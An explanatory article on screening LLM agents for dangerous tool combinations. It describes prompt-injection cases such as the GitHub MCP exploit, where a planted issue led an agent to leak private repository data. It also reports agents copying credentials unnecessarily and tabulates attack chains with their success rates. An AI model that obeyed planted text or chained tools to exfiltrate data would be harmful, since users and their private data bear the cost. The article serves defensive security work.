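# Hazard screening of tool combinations in LLM agents

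## What an agent with several tools is, and what screening looks for

Hazard screening of tool combinations is a computer security practice in which a screener checks an AI agent's tools for combinations that are dangerous even though each tool is harmless alone. Screening takes place before the agent goes into use or after someone gives it a new tool. These agents run on large language models, which by themselves only produce text, predicting one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the host, lets it call tools in a loop and read what they return. A tool is a function that does something the model cannot do by writing alone, such as reading a file or posting a message.

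Take an agent that helps the maintainer of an open-source software project. It has five tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_issues` | Returns bug reports and requests from the project's public tracker, where any stranger can write |
| `read_file` | Returns the contents of a file on the maintainer's machine, private files included |
| `save_file` | Writes text to a file in the project |
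| `send_message` | Posts text to an outside address |
| `run_tests` | Starts the project's test program |

### The agent loop

Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to fix a crash that a user reported. The host puts the request in the context, which is all the text the model receives, along with the name and a short description of each tool. The model outputs a call to `read_issues`, and the host executes it and appends the returned issues to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and calls `read_file` with the path of the faulty source file. The host adds the file to the context too. Next, the model calls `save_file` with corrected code, and then `run_tests`. When the tests pass, the model writes an answer to the maintainer instead of another call, which ends the loop. The model chose each call based on the context so far rather than following a preset sequence, so a different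 issue would have led to different calls.

In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) divide each turn of the loop into decision, execution and reasoning. The risky step is the handoff between one turn's reasoning and the next turn's decision, when the agent uses one tool's output as input to another. In the workflow they describe, the agent checks permission for each call but never for the sequence as a whole.

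In an ordinary program, the handoffs between tools are in the source code, where a reviewer can read them, but an agent chooses them at run time. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), an agent may use any combination of its available tools, which makes it hard to test before deployment.

### Tools, plugins, skills and servers

The maintainer need not have written any of the five tools. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside services. The MCP specification defines three parties: the host, the client (a connector inside the host) and the server. A server is a service that can offer tools for the model to call, data for it to read and message templates for users. In the example, `read_issues` might come from a code-hosting site's server and `send_message` from a chat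 company's.

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the host enforces security boundaries and each server declares its capabilities, meaning the protocol features it supports. In hazard screening, a capability is a security-relevant action that a component can perform, such as reading files or opening a network connection. A server's declaration that it supports tools does not specify which of these actions it can perform.

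Agents also gain abilities from skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can find and load for a particular kind of task. Under the Agent Skills standard, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at start-up. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context and follows them, sometimes running scripts from the folder. Unlike an ordinary software package, a skill is partly prose that the model reads and acts on. "Plugin" is a looser term for an add-on to a host application, and one plugin may bundle tools, skills and server connections. "Component" here means any of these.

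Li and colleagues report that in June 2026 one registry indexed over 1.9 million public skill files, and ClawHub, a marketplace that scans each submission, hosted more than 65,000 skills. A user who installs five of these skills probably has a combination that none of their developers tried.

### Prompt injection

Handoffs are dangerous mainly because models can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with a hidden request to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

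Older software has a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form and a careless program passes them to the database as commands. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets it as one. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent defence, because a model only predicts the next token from a run of tokens and does not distinguish data from instructions. On this view, designers can make attacks rarer and less damaging but may never be able to rule them out.

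Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of the context in tags that give its role (user, tool output and so on) and training the model to give tool output less authority than the user. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of those tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifier to text whose style did not match its tag. It classified the text by style, so a passage that sounded like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning even under a user tag. This confusion is useful to an attacker, who cannot change the tags but can imitate any style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion, as measured by the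 classifier, was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

How often injection works depends on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 tries on a fixed collection of attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. A stronger automated attacker, which had trained on the same coding scenarios, succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts. All of those successes came on requests that a separate safety filter had diverted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

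*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor that hides attacks in long office tasks, gives attack success rates of 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports an even wider spread in tests by the security company Gray Swan, from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even a 2% rate is a poor basis for security when an attacker can easily repeat the attempt.

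Hostile text in the context does not always take effect, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events. Hostile text can also cause harm without the model following it, since, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes, hostile data can do damage through the arguments of a tool call. For example, suppose a stranger files an issue that gives a false contact address for the project's security team. If the maintainer then asks the agent to send that team a crash log, the agent may send it to the stranger while following only the maintainer's instructions.

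### A leak in which every tool works

Suppose a stranger files an issue with the example project. The issue describes a plausible crash and ends with a paragraph telling automated assistants to reproduce it by reading the deployment settings and posting them to the stranger's address. The maintainer asks the agent to summarise the new issues, and `read_issues` returns the text word for word. The model treats the closing paragraph as part of its task and calls `read_file` on the settings, which include the password to the project's database. It then calls `send_message` to send the settings to the stranger. It may well then write the summary the maintainer wanted.

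Each tool worked correctly, so there is no bug to fix. The tracker tool returned what the tracker held, the file tool opened a file that the maintainer had allowed it to open, and the message went where the call directed it. The leak required all three tools. `save_file` and `run_tests` played no part in it, but they pose a separate danger because a test program executes whatever code the project's files contain.

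A real case came close to this. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a weakness in GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, open private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes). Because this one server supplied all three abilities, a stranger's issue could cause private data to be made public. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that Willison lists, usually by closing the outgoing channel, but no vendor can do that for a user who mixes tools from several sources.

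Li and colleagues set up such a mixture in an isolated network with two ClawHub skills that the marketplace had passed as clean. One reads an Outlook inbox and the other sends email. The user asked the agent only to check the inbox and handle what was needed. A phishing message in the inbox asked for the audit correspondence, and the agent sent it to the attacker. The attacker had an advantage in this trial because they knew which skills the agent had and named the sending skill in the message.

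### Hazards, candidates and realisations

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not it ever does. *The Framing Gap* (2026) uses the word this way for an agent that has a confidential value in its context, reads untrusted content and can act on the outside world. The example agent contains a hazard as soon as the maintainer connects its tools, even if no stranger has written anything yet.

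If `send_message` secretly copied every message to the tool's author, an inspector could find the flaw by examining that tool alone. Some researchers look for such flaws by comparing each MCP tool's description with its code. However, *ACaM* (2026) points out that checking tools individually cannot reveal a chain that appears only when the tools work together.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves this point as a theorem. Let C(s) be the set of capabilities of a skill s, and let its capability space G(s) hold every ordered arrangement of one or more distinct capabilities from C(s). Combining two skills pools their capabilities, so the combined space contains both separate spaces. If everything in the combined space is safe, each skill is therefore safe alone, but the reverse does not follow. For example, if `read_file` has only the capability "read" and `send_message` has only "send", their separate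 spaces are {read} and {send}, but the combined space is {read, send, read–send, send–read}. The last two arrangements are in neither separate space, so if either is unsafe, the pair is unsafe even when each tool is safe alone. The proof is a simple subset argument and does not identify which arrangements are unsafe.

To settle that, a screener needs hazard patterns, which are general types of dangerous combination to look for in many systems. The leak above fits a pattern in which an agent reads text from strangers, can access private data and can send data out. Screening means systematically checking all combinations in a defined set to pick out those that need closer study. A flagged combination that nobody has yet confirmed as dangerous is a candidate. A realisation is the event in which an agent carries out the harmful sequence.

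*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) identifies candidate hazards separately from testing whether models act on them. A fixed program checks pairs of skills against ten forbidden patterns and produces the same candidates on every run. Live trials then record whether a model, given the skills, starts calling tools toward the forbidden goal. Because the outcome depends on the model, the prompt and the surrounding software, the paper treats the trials as evidence that a hazard is realised under the tested conditions, not as a measure of how common it is.

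Screening can flag many more candidate combinations than work as attacks. Among 1,062 popular ClawHub skills, Li and colleagues found 829,462 matches with a crude method that linked any skill tagged as a risky source to any skill tagged as a place where data could do harm. They tested a random 500 of these on three agent frameworks, and the attack succeeded in 16.5% of the tests. A stricter method, which also required that the agent could see the first skill's output and control the second skill's input, left 13 candidates, each of which worked on at least one framework. The stricter method probably missed a great many workable combinations, since about 41% of the random sample succeeded on one framework, Hermes.

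### How many combinations there are

Five tools form 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and 1 set of five, for a total of 26 combinations of two or more, which a person can check by hand. In general, n tools form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. Five servers with twenty tools each would supply 100 tools, which form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations of two or more. The 13,598 clean skills in Li and colleagues' full collection form about 92 million pairs.

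Order adds to the screening work, because an agent can leak a private file in a message only if it reads the file before sending the message. The five tools form 20 ordered pairs, and 320 ordered sequences of two or more tools without repeats.

Nobody can run an agent through all the combinations of a large set, so a screen starts with cheap checks and saves the expensive ones for what is left:

1. Label each component with its capabilities, including the private or untrusted data it brings in (a source) and the operations where data can do harm (a sink).
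2. Check every combination in the set against the hazard patterns, and keep the matches as candidates.
3. Trace whether data or instructions could really pass from source to sink through the agent's handoffs.
4. Test the remaining candidates by running the agent on them, away from real systems, to see whether a realisation follows.
5. Act on what the tests confirm, by removing or restricting a component or by requiring a person's approval, and screen again when the set changes.

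## How tools that are safe alone cause harm together

In the example, the stranger's issue steered the agent, which then leaked private data. Steering and leaking are separate mechanisms that can each occur without the other. The table groups the harms from tool combinations under six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What passes between the tools | What comes out | Is an attacker needed? |
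|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Private data | The data, or a file containing it | Private data where outsiders can read it | No |
| Steering | A stranger's text | An instruction or a false value | An action the user did not want | Usually |
| Stored execution | Text containing code or commands | A file, setting or database query | Commands that run with the agent's permissions | Usually |
| Overwriting | Two changes to the same or related data | Nothing, so the agent works from an old copy | Lost work, or an action based on outdated facts | No |
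| Harvesting and corruption | Data from honest tools | Data for a malicious helper, or false results from it | Stolen data or a wrong answer | Yes, as the helper's author |
| Interference | Similar names, huge outputs or unmarked errors | Confusing text in the context | A wrong call or a failed task | No |

Tools can affect each other without passing data directly. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes indirect dependencies, in which one tool writes data to a shared place, such as a file, and another tool reads it later.

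*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found that the MCP specification defined no isolation between servers, and that their outputs were mixed in the context with no record of which server each came from. But full isolation would block useful work, such as reading a configuration file from one server to query a database on another.

### Private data reaching an outward channel

A leak requires one tool that can read private data and another that can put text where outsiders can see it. Either an attacker or an ordinary request can cause one. If the maintainer asks the example agent to send a crash log to an outside expert, and the log contains the database password, the agent may send the password too.

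Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe such an accident in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*. A user asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and then asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The agent does what the user asks both times, but the file contains a private API key, a password that programs use to access a service, so publishing the project exposes the key. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, which shows that it can happen, but not how often. They argue that a fixed rule could prevent it only by a blanket restriction, such as cutting off network access, and that users would soon disable the restriction.

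In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents copy credentials when nobody is attacking them. They gave agents eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a command line. The 147 tasks were office and programming jobs such as exporting a database or writing a deployment script. The researchers planted fake credentials in the files, tables and web pages. Each was a unique string, so a text search of the agent's later tool calls would reveal any copy. Five models produced 3,615 recorded runs.

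Some tasks required the agent to copy credentials because the user had asked it to copy everything. GPT-5.4 copied them in 81.0% of 63 such runs. In other tasks, the user asked for a summary, report or script that the agent could have written without the credentials. The share of these runs in which the agent copied a credential ranged from 11.5% for GPT-5.2 to 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7.

Li, Sun and colleagues call the unnecessary copies policy-violating, although the main test gave the agents no special privacy instructions. Most copies went to files or databases that the user controlled, so they were not yet leaks. But the copies make a leak easier. In Adam and colleagues' example, the key became public because the agent had copied it into a project that the user later published.

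The route that the data took mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 copied a credential in 74.4% of runs when it moved content from a web page to local storage, counting both tasks that required copying and tasks that did not, but in 2.6% when it wrote documentation from files. Among tasks that did not require copying, the type of route accounted for about twice as much of the variation in outcomes as the choice of model (62.2% against 32.0%). The researchers suggest that agents often fail to filter web pages, which reach them as a block of text rather than as separate fields.

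This result favours screening, because a screener can identify many routes from the list of tools before the agent runs. But the researchers wrote all the tasks themselves, so the rates may not hold for real office work. The text search also missed credentials that an agent had encoded or reworded, so the true exposure rates were probably higher.

Instructions helped some models much more than others. Detailed rules with examples cut GPT-5.4's unnecessary copying from 13.9% of runs to 0.3%. Under the same rules, MiniMax-M2.7 still copied credentials in 26.9% of runs, counting both kinds of task. A brief privacy reminder made little difference to any of the three models tested with it.

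Private data can also leak without passing through the model's context. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, give the example of a configuration checker that has no network access and a notifier that isn't allowed to open credential files. The checker reads the credentials and includes them in a report. The notifier then reads the report and posts it to an outside address. A safeguard that inspects only the context could miss this leak because the credentials need not appear there.

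### A stranger's text steering a privileged tool

Steering lets a stranger use permissions that only the user has. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". The stranger is usually an attacker, but someone who means well could also lead an agent to do damage by posting an issue with wrong advice, such as to delete a certain folder.

The GitHub weakness that Willison describes is a case of steering that leads to a leak. Invariant Labs discovered the weakness and described it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025). Its researchers set up a GitHub account with one public project (a Pac-Man game) and several private ones that held personal information. They then posted an issue on the public project with instructions for any agent that read it.

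Acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the project's open issues. The agent found the planted issue and followed its instructions. It fetched information from the private projects and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request gave the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

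No tool in this attack was malicious or broken. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, and that any agent using the server was exposed, whichever model it ran on. The agent had all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

The host application, Claude Desktop, asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who reads each request sees only one plausible call at a time, which makes a harmful sequence hard to recognise.

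The researchers demonstrated this attack using their own account, and they report no success rate. Invariant Labs offers products that detect such attacks. In a later post, Invariant Labs (2025) treats the case as an example of a "toxic flow", a sequence of tool uses that would break security when the agent runs.

### One tool storing what another executes

In the example, `save_file` and `run_tests` together let the agent run any program it can write. If a stranger writes an issue that persuades the agent to save hostile code as a test, the code runs with the maintainer's permissions at the next test run. The agent could also cause harm without an attacker, for example by writing a faulty clean-up test that deletes the wrong folder.

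The text can sit unused for a long time between the two steps. Shah and Kathrotia tested attacks in which an agent alters a test or build file during one session and an automated build runs it later. The attacks succeeded in 8 of 30 trials.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes a case in which this mechanism combined with ordinary bugs in Anthropic's software. Git, the program that most software projects use to record changes to their files, can run commands named in a project's settings when it handles certain files. Anthropic's Git server had no general tool for writing files, and its file server could write files but not run them. An attacker whose text reached an agent with both servers could get the agent to write a harmful setting through the file server and then trigger it through the Git server.

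However, the Git server was unsafe even on its own. It accepted folders outside the user's configured project, and another flaw let an attacker overwrite files without help from a second server. Cyata, a security company, first reported problems to Anthropic in June 2025, and Anthropic fixed them in December. The findings became public on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). Cyata recommends that even users who have installed the fix check which servers they run together.

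### One tool overwriting state on which another relies

Suppose the example agent reads a source file and starts correcting it. Meanwhile, the maintainer edits the same file by hand. The agent then calls `save_file` with its own complete version and erases the maintainer's edit. Here the harm occurs because no information passes between the tools to show that the agent's copy is out of date.

*CoAgent* (2026) calls this kind of write a blind write, because it sets a value regardless of what was there before. A tool that adds a line to a list is less dangerous, because its change builds on the existing contents. The agent can also introduce errors without overwriting anyone's work. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) distinguishes a direct conflict, where someone else has changed the file the agent is about to write, from a stale dependency, where someone has changed another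 file the agent relied on. For example, the agent may add a call to a function that the maintainer has just renamed in a different file. A screen that checks only for two tools writing to the same file would miss this.

In a small experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared record at the same time. Agents overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials, as expected in a system that kept only the last write, and they got no warning. *S-Bus* also cites an analysis of 200 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. In those built with LangGraph, a popular framework, consistency errors made up 23–31% of failures.

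These studies concern several agents working at once, but a single agent can have the same problem whenever a person or another program changes its data. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed its checks and then puts the snapshot into use. If the snapshot fails a new check between those two steps, an action that looked valid becomes harmful.

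Some changes are harmless, though. An audit note might also give the snapshot a new version number but leave it fit for use. A safeguard that blocks the agent after any change would therefore stop safe actions too. Zheng and colleagues instead consider checking, when the agent writes, the particular facts that make the action safe.

### A tool that harvests or corrupts data from others

Suppose the maintainer installs a sixth tool that is described as checking the format of outgoing messages. The agent may now pass it every message before calling `send_message`. If the tool's author is dishonest, the tool can keep a copy of each message or return an altered version. This example only loosely fits the idea of tools that are safe alone, because one of them is malicious. But without the other tools, the malicious one would have little to steal or corrupt.

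*Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, examined how a malicious tool gets an agent to call it. The tool's developer writes a description that makes it sound useful alongside a popular tool. For instance, one real tool finds financial news but needs a company's stock symbol rather than its name. The researchers added a helper tool described as looking up the symbol, and the agent called it first, even though the model could have supplied the symbol itself. A malicious helper can then return the wrong symbol. In one test, this turned a request about Netflix into a request about Nike.

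To find out how many real tools were vulnerable to this, the researchers built Chord, a program that generates a malicious companion for a given tool and tests it on an agent. They started with 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and could set up 66 of them for testing. The companions inserted themselves before or after 50 of the 66 tools. They harvested data from 48 and corrupted the inputs or results of 45.

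A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded at least once in five rounds, so these figures measure how many tools an attacker could exploit, not how reliably. The researchers also assumed that the user had already installed the malicious tool. They consider this realistic because developers often install tools in bundles, and LangChain's documentation recommends doing so.

More capable models were more vulnerable in this study. When the companion was meant to run before the real tool, the agent called the companion in 75.2% of tests with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama-4-Scout. Li, Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker models failing to identify how the tools depended on each other. Another possible reason is that the companions suited GPT-4o best, because the researchers used it to write them.

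The researchers also tested four existing defences, three of them against prompt injection, on a sample of ten tools. With a companion placed before the real tool, insertion succeeded in 60–77% of tests with these defences and 78% without them. The defences had little to detect because the companion's output looked like a normal part of the task.

### Names and outputs that interfere

Non-malicious tools can also confuse an agent just by being available together. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where reasonable tools or agents make each other less effective. The agent may take more steps, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

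Microsoft surveyed two public registries and launched 1,470 different MCP servers. It found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common shared name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers, and nine servers had a tool named `send_message`. If the maintainer of the example project connected a second chat service with its own `send_message`, the agent might post an internal note to the wrong service. Some hosts prevent exact clashes by adding a prefix to each name or refusing to load both tools, but neither method helps an agent choose between similar names such as `web_search` and `search_web`.

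Tool outputs can interfere too. Microsoft had GPT-4.1 write and run tests for each server. Most tools returned 98 tokens or fewer, but the tool with the largest outputs averaged 557,766 tokens, more than fits in GPT-5's context window. Even an output that fits can take up so much of the context that the model performs worse on the rest of the task.

Errors may also look like ordinary results. MCP has a flag that marks a result as an error, but GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 results without the flag as error messages. An agent that mistakes such a message for data may pass it to the next tool. The count depends on GPT-4.1's classifications, and it may include extra errors because many servers required a login that the tests lacked.

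An agent that can reach one service through several tools can also lose track of the service's state. Microsoft describes a system that can use GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. If the agent switches to another branch (a parallel version of the project) in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, so the agent could then change the wrong version.

The survey measured conditions that make interference likely, not how often it harmed anyone. With many combinations, interference would only slow a task or make it fail. Confusion is more serious when one of the tools can send, delete or pay for something.

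### The eight hazard classes

Shah and Kathrotia instead classify the harms by what an attacker achieves. Their eight classes fall under three headings: breaches of confidentiality (H1 and H8), damage to integrity (H4, H5 and H6) and loss of control over what runs (H2, H3 and H7). For each class, the table shows the closest of the six mechanisms above and the attack success rate over 35 tasks, using Gemini 3.5 Flash with no special defence.

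| Class | Example of a chain | Closest mechanism | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: Credential exfiltration | A checker puts credentials in a report, and a notifier posts it | Leak | 94.3% |
| H2: Git hook persistence | A setup tool stores a script that Git later runs automatically | Stored execution | 97.1% |
| H3: Subshell command injection | A formatter saves text that a test runner executes as a command | Stored execution | 57.1% |
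| H4: Database clobbering | A cleaner lists files, and a purge tool overwrites database files from the list | Overwriting | 94.3% |
| H5: Build pipeline poisoning | A template tool saves text that another tool adds to the automated build | Stored execution | 97.1% |
| H6: Cryptographic downgrade | A log records a connection error, and a settings tool turns off security checks | Steering | 100.0% |
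| H7: Database privilege escalation | A tool drafts a grant of full rights, and a database client executes it | Stored execution | 94.3% |
| H8: Stealth egress tunnelling | Tools set up a disguised channel and send data through it | Leak | 5.7% |

H8 had a low rate because most runs stalled before the agent finished setting up the channel. Newer models carried out more of the attacks. Across 354 trials that also included more advanced attacks, the success rate was 72.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

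Five scanners that examine one tool at a time flagged none of the 32 tools behind these attacks. That result is defensible, because the same tools were also used in 100 harmless tasks. Many of the attacks needed no hidden instructions. A work order could ask the agent, as a colleague might, to check the configuration, compile a report and post it to a given address.

All eight classes assume an attacker and honest tools, so they leave out malicious helpers, interference, and accidents such as the published API key. H4 covers destroying data but not an agent acting on an outdated copy.

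It is hard to judge how bad the result is from the six mechanisms alone. Four of the eight classes fall under one mechanism, stored execution, but a script that survives on the maintainer's machine and a grant of full database rights do different damage and need different repairs. A screener could use the mechanisms to find candidate combinations and the classes to decide which to examine first.

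Neither classification clearly covers misplaced trust between non-malicious tools. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of it in simulated environments. In one, called trust transfer, a skill produces a favourable security review, and the agent then takes a dangerous step such as installing a harmful skill. This succeeded in more than 96.5% of trials on four of the five models.

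In authorisation confusion, the agent mistakes advice for permission. For example, a note that a request "appears documented" may lead it to approve the request. Such notes raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. Xie and colleagues point out that the text need not contain an instruction. It can also come from a tool the user trusts, so a screen that treats only text from untrusted sources as dangerous would miss it.

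## Labelling each component and checking pairs against forbidden patterns

To use a hazard pattern, a screener has to know which tools fit it. The shortest patterns need only three labels, so a person can apply them to a small agent without software.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule, published in June 2025, is that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta:

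- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- a means of communicating externally that could carry the data out

Besides tools that send messages, the last item covers tools that request a web page, load an image or give the user a link to click, because these can send out stolen text in the web address. One tool can supply several items. An email reader, for instance, gives an agent both private data and text from strangers.

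To apply the rule, a screener labels each tool with the items it supplies and checks whether the tools together cover all three. The example agent has the full trifecta, with `read_file`, `read_issues` and `send_message` supplying the three items in that order. Disconnecting `send_message` might not fix this, because a test started by `run_tests` could also send data over the network. That tool needs the communication label too unless the maintainer blocks its network access.

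The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, called this its one problem, because an attacker can make an agent do worse things than leak data. For example, a stranger could file an issue that gets the example agent to save and run code that deletes the maintainer's files. The trifecta also leaves out accidental leaks, which can happen without untrusted content.

### The Agents Rule of Two

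Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file or a database. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

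Meta gives the example of an email assistant that has all three properties. Its developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment without real mail, or C by having the user check each draft before it goes out. An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

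Meta's original diagram marked each combination of two properties as safe. Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without B. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to the user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule depend on how broadly the screener applies B. If the maintainer disconnects `read_file`, the agent can still save a stranger's code and run it on the maintainer's machine. The agent breaks the rule if the maintainer counts that machine as a sensitive system, but passes if the maintainer applies B only to private data.

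Meta lists other gaps, including agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges and users who approve a warning without reading it. An agent with B and C but no untrusted input satisfies the rule but could still publish an API key by accident.

### Where labels come from

Under both rules, the user does the labelling. For a larger set of tools, a screener can take labels from the tool makers' declarations, text patterns, program analysis or a language model.

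MCP lets a server's developer attach four optional yes-or-no hints to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host should assume the worst where a hint is missing. Many servers omit the hints, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A server can also supply false hints, so under the specification, hosts should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust.

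Even accurate hints can mislead. The maker of `read_file` could correctly mark it as read-only and closed to the outside world, so it would look like the safest kind of tool. A host might then let the agent call it without asking for approval, although it supplies the private data in the leak. None of the four hints marks private data. Five proposals for new hints and related features were open in March 2026, including one for secrets. But the Model Context Protocol post notes that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, which no hint on a single tool can describe.

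A tool's description is also a declaration by its maker, and it may not match the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93%. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves each city the user asks about and sends it to an analytics service.

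Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare the descriptions with the code. Models tend to agree with the way a question is phrased, so the researchers asked both whether a description matched the code and whether it did not, and used a further prompt to settle conflicting answers. Overclaiming, where a description includes something the code does not do, was especially common. In a hazard screen, an overclaim causes at worst a false alarm, while an omission can hide a real hazard. The 9.93% therefore probably overstates how often labels based on descriptions would miss a hazard.

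The other methods look at the component itself. A text search for signs such as web addresses or download commands is fast and gives the same labels every time, but it can't distinguish a program that does something from one that only mentions it. Program analysis can make that distinction because it follows data through the code, but it often can't determine what the code is for. A language model can judge purpose, but it makes mistakes in following long chains, and a misleading description may lead it to the wrong label.

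### Program analysis first, then a model

*ACaM*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, combines program analysis with a language model. The program analysis decides every label it can, and the model fills in only what remains. Each component gets 19 standard labels, such as whether it reads secrets, writes files, starts other programs or sends data out. Almost all of these take the value yes, no or unknown. The labelling has four main steps:

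1. Program analysis finds the agent's tools and the channels through which data moves, such as files, network calls and shared memory. It marks each channel as public, internal or secret. The model may raise a mark to a more secret level but never lower it.
2. The analysis follows the marked data through the code and locks every label that the code settles.
3. The model fills in the open labels, one component at a time. For example, code that checks a user's role and code that checks a user's language look alike to the analysis, but only the first controls privileges.
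4. The analysis runs again to work out labels that depend on other components.

The last step matters for combinations. In the paper's example, one tool fetches news with a secret access token and keeps the token in shared memory. A second tool uploads that memory to a service that stores the user's preferences. The second tool leaks nothing by itself, so the model labels it "no, unless the news tool writes a secret into the shared memory". The analysis then finds that the news tool does write one there and changes the label to yes. Fixed labels for each tool can't cover this case, because the right label depends on which other tools the agent has.

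The researchers tested the labels on 24 agents they had annotated by hand. Ten were real, and the other 14 were copies of these with planted leaks. They scored each method by its F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of true answers it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 | Average time per agent | Average model cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program analysis and model | 0.983 | 57 seconds | $0.77 |
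| Program analysis alone | 0.934 | 5 seconds | None |
| Model alone | 0.814 | 112 seconds | $0.42 |

The model-only score is generous because it uses the best of 12 set-ups for each agent, whereas the time and cost in that row are averages.

Adding the model to the program analysis raised the score more on the copies with planted leaks (from 0.923 to 0.993) than on the unmodified agents (from 0.944 to 0.973). The researchers planted the leaks themselves, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Most of the accuracy came from the program analysis. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the combined method still scored 0.952.

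The same division of labour helped reconstruct the planted leaks. Models working alone usually named the secret and the place where it left the agent, but they failed to give the full chain of steps between them 40% of the time, compared with 7% for the combined method. In 43 unmodified agents, *ACaM* found 123 paths that an attacker might use to run code or expose credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 exist in the code and built working attacks for ten of the more serious findings across all categories.

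The method requires Python source code and excludes remote services and deliberately obscured programs. When it cannot resolve a piece of code, it labels that code unknown rather than safe. A screener could treat an unknown label as a yes until someone checks it, but this would cause more false alarms.

### SkillReact's forbidden patterns

*When Safe Skills Collide* (June 2026) uses text patterns, the cheapest kind of automatic labelling, to screen skills from a whole registry. The static part of its framework, SkillReact, searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities:

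- file read
- file write
- network out (sending data or requests)
- network in (accepting connections)
- environment read (reading settings that a program receives from the system, which often include keys)
- process start
- credential access
- system information

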